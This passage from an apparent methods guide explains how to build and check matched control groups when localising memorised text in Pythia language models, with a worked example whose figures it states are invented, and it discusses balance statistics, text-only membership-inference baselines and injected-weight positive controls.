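Difference in differences again solves this, with the uninserted documents as the comparison group. Random assignment makes the parallel-trends assumption much safer than it is for naturally memorised text. The correction probably matters less for Huang and colleagues, who injected only 4 to 10 sequences in each run, but they could check this by measuring other recent text from the same sources.

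The OLMo results also show that one exposure is far from enough for verbatim recall. The average effect across all newly seen documents was 0.0221 nats per token, or about 0.7 nats over 32 tokens, which only doubles the probability of the full continuation. The effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 nats per token at 32 copies. That would lower a paper's loss from 2.5 to about 1.8, still too high for the model to reproduce most passages verbatim. A localisation study therefore needs texts with many more copies, or a model that memorises more easily.

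Wei and colleagues also trained models that saw the inserted texts during only part of training. By the end of training, the models had not memorised texts inserted in the first quarter, but they had memorised texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. These models saw the same texts equally often and trained on the same amount of data, so comparing them separates remembering a text from merely having been trained on it. A comparison with a standard model cannot do this.

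### Does inserted text behave like natural text?

The result depends partly on what text researchers insert. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories. In one experiment they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times, and in the other they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then tried to locate the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switch them off.

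Removing the random strings did less damage to the model's general ability than removing the ordinary stories. One localisation method worked well on the strings but poorly on the stories. Inserting random tokens could therefore make memorisation look more localised than it is for natural text. The experiment used only about 16 million training tokens, so the difference may not be the same size in Pythia.

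Ordinary prose is a better choice, and there is some evidence that injected prose behaves like naturally memorised text. Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of a prefix with that of unrelated text, and found that some memorised tokens did not depend on the prefix. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, for example, the "much" in "thank you very much" depends on the words just before it. They saw similar patterns in injected sequences in the 160M model and 50 naturally memorised ones in the 6.9B model.

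Inserted texts are usually exact copies that stand alone, whereas much of what Pythia memorises is boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions and often appears in the middle of a document. This difference could affect how a model stores the text. Wei and colleagues found that, when biographies were inserted many times, the 8B model was better at recalling a person's details from the name alone if the insertions were paraphrases instead of exact copies. To imitate natural boilerplate, a study could insert variants of each text into longer documents and also choose the number of variants at random.

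## Building and checking a matched set: a worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the 1,024 attention heads in the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B respond to memorised text. The study needs memorised sequences, controls that resemble them, and evidence that the resemblance is close enough. All figures for this study are invented, and any results from published work are given with their source.

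### Measuring the sequences

The study starts with 2,000 sequences from the public list for this model. On a second run, the model reproduces 1,800 of them, and the researcher drops the other 200. For controls, the researcher draws 400,000 unlisted sequences from the training data and rejects about 20,000 as near misses or as text that the model can recite from a different prefix, leaving about 380,000 candidates. Every sequence is the first 64 tokens of a training context, so all have the same length and position.

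The researcher then records four properties of each sequence:

- Copies: the exact count of the continuation in the training corpus.
- Text type: the Pile component, a code or prose label, and whether the sequence is a candidate for recitation, reconstruction or recollection.
- Rarity: the corpus frequency of the rarest token, separately for the prefix and the continuation.
- Baseline loss: estimated as the average of two substitutes with different weaknesses.

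Copy counts and token frequencies span several orders of magnitude, so the researcher takes their base-10 logarithms. The researcher then repeats the same steps for a second control group, matched on final loss instead of baseline loss.

### Exact matching and bins

Exact matching accepts a control only if it has the same value as the memorised sequence for the property being matched. It suits properties with a few distinct values, such as text type, but works badly for baseline loss, because hardly any two sequences have exactly the same loss.

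Numeric variables can be matched exactly after they are grouped into bins. Stuart calls this coarsened exact matching and credits it to Iacus, King and Porro. In the example, each copy count from 1 to 5 has its own bin, and the next bins are 6 to 11, 12 to 23, 24 to 47 and so on. Except in the open-ended top bin, two sequences in the same bin have copy counts that differ by less than a factor of two, a much narrower range than Arnold's tenfold bands.

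The further apart the groups are at the start, the finer the bins need to be. Stuart cites Cochran's result that five classes remove at least 90% of the bias from a single continuous covariate. In the example, the memorised sequences exceed the candidates by 1.56 standard deviations in log copies. Five bins could leave a tenth of that difference, about 0.16, which is still too much by the usual standard, so five might not be enough.

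Each additional property multiplies the number of cells. With three categories, 22 Pile components, two code labels and 15 copy bins, there are 1,980 cells for 1,800 memorised sequences. Some cells contain thousands of the 380,000 candidates, but a memorised sequence has no match if its cell contains none.

### Nearest neighbours

Within each cell, the researcher still has to choose the candidate that is closest in rarity and baseline loss. The Mahalanobis distance combines several numerical properties into one measure:

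$$D_{ij} = (X_i - X_j)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (X_i - X_j)$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the lists of properties for two sequences, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those properties among the candidates. For two properties with correlation $r$, and differences of $a$ and $b$ measured in standard deviations, this becomes

$$D = \frac{a^2 - 2rab + b^2}{1 - r^2}$$

Suppose that token frequency and baseline loss have a correlation of −0.6, because text made of common words is usually easier to predict. One candidate has a token frequency 0.5 higher than the memorised sequence and a loss 0.5 lower, which gives a distance of 0.31. A second candidate is 0.5 higher on both, which gives a distance of 1.25. The individual differences are the same size for both candidates, but the second combination is unusual and suggests a different kind of text.

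Stuart reports that the Mahalanobis distance works well with fewer than eight covariates, but less well with many covariates or with values that are far from normally distributed. This is another reason to put copies in bins and leave only a few properties for the distance.

The nearest candidate may still be a poor match. A caliper sets a maximum difference, beyond which the memorised sequence stays unmatched. The example uses a quarter of a standard deviation of baseline loss, or 0.2 nats. The full procedure is:

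1. Find the candidates in the same cell as the memorised sequence.
2. Remove those whose baseline loss differs by more than 0.2 nats.
3. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, based on baseline loss and the rarest token in the continuation.
4. If no candidate remains, drop the memorised sequence and record its properties.

This procedure is "greedy" because it can give an early sequence a control even when a later sequence has no other close match. Optimal matching instead minimises the total distance across all pairs. According to Stuart, the two methods select much the same controls, but optimal matching produces closer pairs. Closer pairs matter for experiments that copy activity from one member of a pair to the other, but they make little difference when comparing group averages.

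Reusing controls helps where they are scarce, as with templates, but it can leave the result dependent on a few sequences. If control $j$ serves $w_j$ times, the effective number of controls is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If 100 memorised templates share 10 controls, with one control matched to 55 templates and each of the other nine matched to 5, the effective number of controls is about 3.

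Where good controls are plentiful, using several per memorised sequence reduces noise. Using three controls instead of one would lower the standard error of the difference by about 18%, if responses vary equally in both groups. However, the extra controls match no more closely than the best one, so they also tend to worsen the balance.

### Propensity scores and weighting

A propensity score summarises all the covariates as one number, the probability that a sequence with those properties belongs to the memorised group. Researchers usually estimate it with logistic regression and match sequences whose scores are similar. Among sequences with the same true score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. Matching on the score can therefore balance dozens of properties at once.

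The study's sampling does not distort the matches. Memorised text makes up about 0.5% of this sample and over 1% of the corpus, but this discrepancy shifts every sequence's log-odds by the same amount. It therefore does not change the differences in log-odds between sequences, which Stuart recommends for matching.

Two sequences with the same score may not resemble each other. A psalm with many copies could have the same score as a rarely copied build file. Such differences should cancel out over the whole group, but these pairs are useless for comparing individual sequences. Stuart suggests first matching exactly on the key covariates, then matching on the score among the sequences that match exactly.

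Weighting uses the score without selecting pairs. Each memorised sequence has a weight of 1, and each control with score $e$ has a weight of $e/(1-e)$. In the example, code makes up 45% of the memorised sequences (810 of 1,800) but 10% of the candidates (38,000 of 380,000). Weighting on this property alone would raise code's share of the controls to 45%.

| | Memorised | Candidates | Weight per candidate | Weighted total |
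|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 810 | 38,000 | 0.0213 | 810 |
| Prose | 990 | 342,000 | 0.0029 | 990 |

After weighting, the candidates are also 45% code. Weighting on more properties can give a few controls very large weights. For example, a control with a score of 0.98 counts 49 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

Weighting suits measurements that take little enough compute to make on every candidate, such as a head's average attention to rare tokens. Ablation and activation patching would require running 380,000 sequences through the model for every head, which is impractical, so a matched sample is the better choice for them.

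### Balance before and after matching

The first round of matching finds controls for 1,400 of the 1,800 memorised sequences. The standard check is the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{X}_{\text{mem}} - \bar{X}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{mem}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{mem}}$ is the standard deviation in the full memorised group. Using the same value before and after matching ensures that a change in the SMD comes from the means and not from the divisor. For baseline loss, with $s_{\text{mem}} = 0.8$:

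$$\text{before} = \frac{1.90 - 2.90}{0.8} = -1.25, \qquad \text{after} = \frac{2.10 - 2.15}{0.8} = -0.06$$

Many applied studies treat an absolute SMD below 0.1 as acceptable. Stuart reports a looser limit of 0.25 from Rubin, above which regression cannot be trusted to correct the remaining difference.

| Property | Memorised, all | Candidates | SMD before | Memorised, matched | Controls, matched | SMD after |
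|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log copies | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| Baseline loss | 1.90 | 2.90 | −1.25 | 2.10 | 2.15 | −0.06 |
| Rarest token, continuation | 5.10 | 4.70 | 0.50 | 5.05 | 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Rarest token, prefix | 4.80 | 4.85 | −0.06 | 4.83 | 4.71 | 0.15 |

The balance on the prefix got worse. Stuart warns that this can happen to covariates that differ little at first, and here the distance did not include the prefix. Since a distinctive prefix may help a model recall a passage, the researcher adds it to the distance and matches again. Repeating the matching is legitimate as long as nobody has yet looked at how any head responds.

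The variance ratio compares the groups' spread by dividing one group's variance by the other's. Rubin suggests that it should lie between 0.5 and 2. He applied this range to the propensity score and to the part of each covariate that the score does not explain, but the ratio for the covariate itself is a useful first check. For baseline loss in the matched groups, the standard deviations are 0.70 and 0.68, so the ratio is 0.70²/0.68², or about 1.06.

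Two groups can have equal means and variances and still differ. Suppose half the memorised sequences had a baseline loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 3, while the controls' losses were normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The SMD would be 0 and the variance ratio 1, but half the memorised sequences would have a loss of 1 or less, compared with only 16% of the controls. A neuron that responds only to very easy text would therefore respond to a larger share of the memorised sequences than of the controls.

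The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic detects this. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$\text{KS} = \max_x \left| F_{\text{mem}}(x) - F_{\text{control}}(x) \right|$$

In this case it is at least 0.34. A quantile–quantile plot graphs the same comparison, and its points lie on a straight diagonal if the distributions are identical. Stuart also recommends checking squares and products of covariates. Products can reveal, for instance, that two groups with the same amount of code and the same number of rare tokens differ in where those tokens occur, mostly in code in one group and mostly in prose in the other.

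### Why a non-significant t-test does not show balance

A t-test asks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, and the answer depends heavily on the sample size. With $n$ sequences in each group and equal standard deviations, the test statistic is roughly

$$t \approx \text{SMD} \times \sqrt{n/2}$$

An SMD of 0.3 gives a highly significant $t = 7.9$ with 1,400 sequences per group, but a non-significant 1.2 with 32 per group, the size that Eichin and colleagues used. The imbalance is the same in both cases and would bias a comparison of heads by the same amount. A researcher could make the difference non-significant just by discarding sequences at random. For this reason Stuart, citing Austin among others, advises against using significance tests to measure balance.

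Small groups are also a problem for the SMD. With 32 sequences in each group, the means of two random samples from the same population would differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations about 69% of the time. Even though this imbalance arises by chance, it can affect the result. Matching can remove it, but so many properties would need correcting that a larger sample is usually better.

### Can a classifier tell the groups apart from the text alone?

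A balance table covers only the properties that the researcher thought to measure. A more general test is to train a classifier on the text of the sequences, with no access to the model under study. If the classifier predicts the group of unseen sequences better than chance, the groups still differ systematically in their text.

The test comes from research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. These studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is no better than guessing). In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on Pythia, using members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test sets. No method had an AUC above 0.6 outside GitHub text. The researchers attribute much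 better results in earlier work to non-members written later than the members.

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how well such differences in the text separate members from non-members. They trained a random forest only on how often common words occurred in each document. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark of Wikipedia events from before and after a model's training, it reached an AUC of 0.99, mostly by using years such as 2014 and 2023. It also separated two sets of old books almost perfectly, although the compilers had matched them on publication date. The two sets had different Project Gutenberg template text at the beginning and end of the books. Removing the first and last tenth of each book still left an AUC of 0.89.

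In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), text-only methods beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks tested. On WikiMIA, with 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, a text-only classifier identified 94.7% of the members, against 43.2% for the best attack that used a model. The published attacks' results are therefore not clear evidence that the models had memorised anything.

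One of their cases shows that members and non-members matched on average can still differ in their outliers. An image-caption benchmark had used a classifier, trained to tell members from non-members, to select a subset in which the two were hard to distinguish on average. Das and colleagues could still identify 8.9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, because a few captions contained telltale details such as Cyrillic letters. Such outliers matter in localisation when a study scores each component by its largest response, as Stoehr and colleagues did with gradients.

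Filtering the controls can itself make them differ from the members. Duan and colleagues found that many Pile non-members share phrases with the training data, so they also prepared versions without the non-members most similar to that data. Meeus and colleagues ran their word-count classifier on both the random split and the filtered versions.

| Pile component | Random split | Mild filter | Strict filter |
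|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| PubMed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GitHub | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The strict filter removed non-members if more than 20% of their seven-word phrases occurred in the training data, so the remaining text was unusual. A rule that rejects near misses from a control group also favours unusual text, so the text-only test should follow the labelling step as well as the matching.

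### Applying the test to the matched set

For 64-token sequences, a logistic regression on token counts, line breaks and digits is a reasonable choice. A pretrained language model would be a poor choice because it may have memorised the same famous passages and could identify them that way.

All near-copies of a sequence must go into the same part of the split, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier can learn a licence from the training part and recognise a near-copy of it in the test part. Das and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with books, where their AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when no author appeared in both parts.

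In the example, the AUC is 0.93 for the unmatched groups and 0.68 after the first round of matching. Closing HTML tags are the strongest clues to which group a sequence belongs to. Both groups contain 42% code, but the memorised code is mostly web page markup, while the controls contain more Python and C. The researcher splits the code label into markup and program code, includes the prefix in the matching distance, and matches again. The new set has 1,120 pairs, with an SMD below 0.1 for every property and an AUC of 0.53. With a fifth of the pairs held out for testing, the AUC from random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.53 is compatible with guessing.

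A result near 0.5 does not rule out a remaining difference, since a better classifier might find one. Meeus and colleagues describe their own scores as a lower bound for this reason. The result is still a useful baseline for judging attack scores. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a word-count baseline of 0.49 and AUCs of 0.58 to 0.59 for several common attacks, so the attacks' modest success is unlikely to come from vocabulary. If the baseline had been 0.60, vocabulary alone could have explained those scores.

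### Localising, with negative controls

The researcher measures the heads only after building and checking the matched set. With 1,024 heads, about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the researcher uses a permutation test to set a fairer threshold. They randomly swap the "memorised" and "control" labels within pairs, record the largest difference for any head, and repeat this 1,000 times. A head counts as significant only if its real difference exceeds 95% of those maxima.

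In the example, 14 heads pass when the controls are matched on baseline loss. Six of them also pass when the controls are matched on final loss, so those six do more than track confidence. The permutation test rules out noise, but not a leftover imbalance between the groups.

To test for that imbalance, the researcher can run a negative control, which repeats the same search on two groups of non-memorised text. One group has at most five copies and the other has at least 50, and they are matched on every other property. Stuart lists a comparison between control groups among the tests for hidden bias. If the ten highest-ranking heads in the original search and in the control search were unrelated, the two lists would share only 0.1 heads on average. Sharing six would suggest that the "memorisation heads" mainly respond to frequent text.

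Suppose four of the six remaining heads also separate the two frequency groups. This doesn't rule them out entirely, because the model may have partly memorised text it has seen 50 times. But the researcher can no longer attribute these heads' responses to memorisation alone. That leaves two heads for the ablation test against equally predictable text.

Another negative control changes the model instead of the text. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeated its test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any accuracy the blind model achieved had to come from differences between the datasets, so only the original model's advantage over it counted. For the Pythia study, the blind model would be one of similar size trained on another corpus. Its heads do not correspond to Pythia's, but its best head should separate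 the groups less well than Pythia's best head does. Like estimates of baseline loss, this control works best on text specific to the Pile.

### A positive control: weights with a known answer

Even a perfectly matched comparison is useless if the localisation method cannot find stored text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested this by writing text into weights of their choice:

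1. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended.
2. For each sentence, they chose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random.
3. They trained only those neurons' output weights on the sentence until the loss fell below 0.05, and froze everything else.
4. They gave the altered model to each localisation method, which had to pick out the neurons.

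The table gives the share of the altered neurons that each method found in the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B.

| Method | 1% altered, 1% selected | 0.1% altered, 0.1% selected | 0.1% altered, 0.5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 73.9% |
| Activations | 7.8% | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.2% |
| Zero-Out | 10.6% | 16.5% | 26.6% |
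| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming search for a small set of neurons that is enough to keep the loss on the sentence low. The other three methods score each neuron separately, by the size of its output, its accumulated gradients, or the effect of switching it off.

All five methods did far better than chance, so they can detect real storage. But in the first two columns, even the best method chose the wrong neuron more than half the time. In the last column, Hard Concrete found 86.7% of the altered neurons, but it selected five times as many neurons as had been altered, so only about 17% of its selections were correct.

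The benchmark is easier than the real task in one respect, because its main test doesn't require a method to find the right layer. The altered neurons were spread across all layers, and each method selected the same percentage in every layer. Many studies of Pythia claim to find the right layer, and a study of that kind should write text into a few known layers and check that the method identifies them. It should also include attention weights, since Chang and colleagues altered only MLP neurons.

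*LACUNA* adds that the injection changed the selected weights without balancing this against general language modelling, so the stored text may be more isolated than natural memories. It also explains that agreement between localisation methods is a weaker check than injection, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that Pythia had memorised during its original training. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one sequence. In the 2.8B model, accuracy on that sequence fell by 53.2 percentage points, and accuracy on other memorised sequences fell by 10.5. Switching off random neurons reduced both by only 0.3 points. The selected neurons therefore matter for recalling the target sequence, but some of them also matter for recalling other memorised text.

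Here the controls were other memorised sequences, which can show whether neurons are specific to one passage but not whether they are specific to memorisation. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same neurons to memorise related text. The neurons could also handle addresses in general, and a control group of non-memorised addresses would show whether they do.

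### What matching costs

Of the 1,800 memorised sequences in the example, 680 (38%) have no acceptable control. The first 400 to drop out were mostly licences and page templates, the text that Pythia memorises most easily. They had a geometric mean of about 200 copies and a baseline loss of 1.2, compared with 25 copies and 2.1 for the sequences that remained.

The result therefore describes only the memorised sequences that have a matched control. Suppose one head scores 1 point higher on these sequences than on their controls, but would score 3 points higher on the unmatched sequences if they had controls too. The study would report a difference of 1 point, although the average over all 1,800 is about 1.8. A wider caliper would keep more sequences but worsen the balance between the groups. Running the analysis with both a narrow and a wide caliper shows whether the choice affects the result.

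Unmeasured differences remain, and a short calculation shows how large they would have to be. Suppose that a surviving head scores 0.6 higher on memorised text, and that some hidden feature of the text raises its score by 2 wherever it occurs. To explain the whole difference, the feature would have to be 30 percentage points more common in the memorised group, because $2 \times 0.30 = 0.6$. A classifier that used such a feature would reach an AUC of

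$$0.5 + \frac{0.30}{2} = 0.65$$

The text-only test gave 0.53, so a hidden explanation would need either a feature that token counts do not capture, such as word order, or one with a stronger effect on the head. A feature that raised the head's score by 10 would need a difference of only 6 points between the two sets, which the classifier could easily miss.

### What a paper should report

Most of this information fits into one appendix table and a data file:

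- the exact model and version of the memorised list, the labelling rule, and the numerical precision
- the number of sequences left after each step, and the properties of the memorised sequences that dropped out
- how the study measured each covariate, including which version of the corpus it searched for copies
- the matching method, the caliper, and how often it reused controls
- the SMD, variance ratio and KS statistic for each covariate before and after matching, within each category of memorised text
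- the text-only classifier's AUC, its features, and how the study separated near-copies
- the localisation result for each control group, with the negative and positive controls
- the positions of both groups' sequences in the training data, so that others can rebuild the comparison
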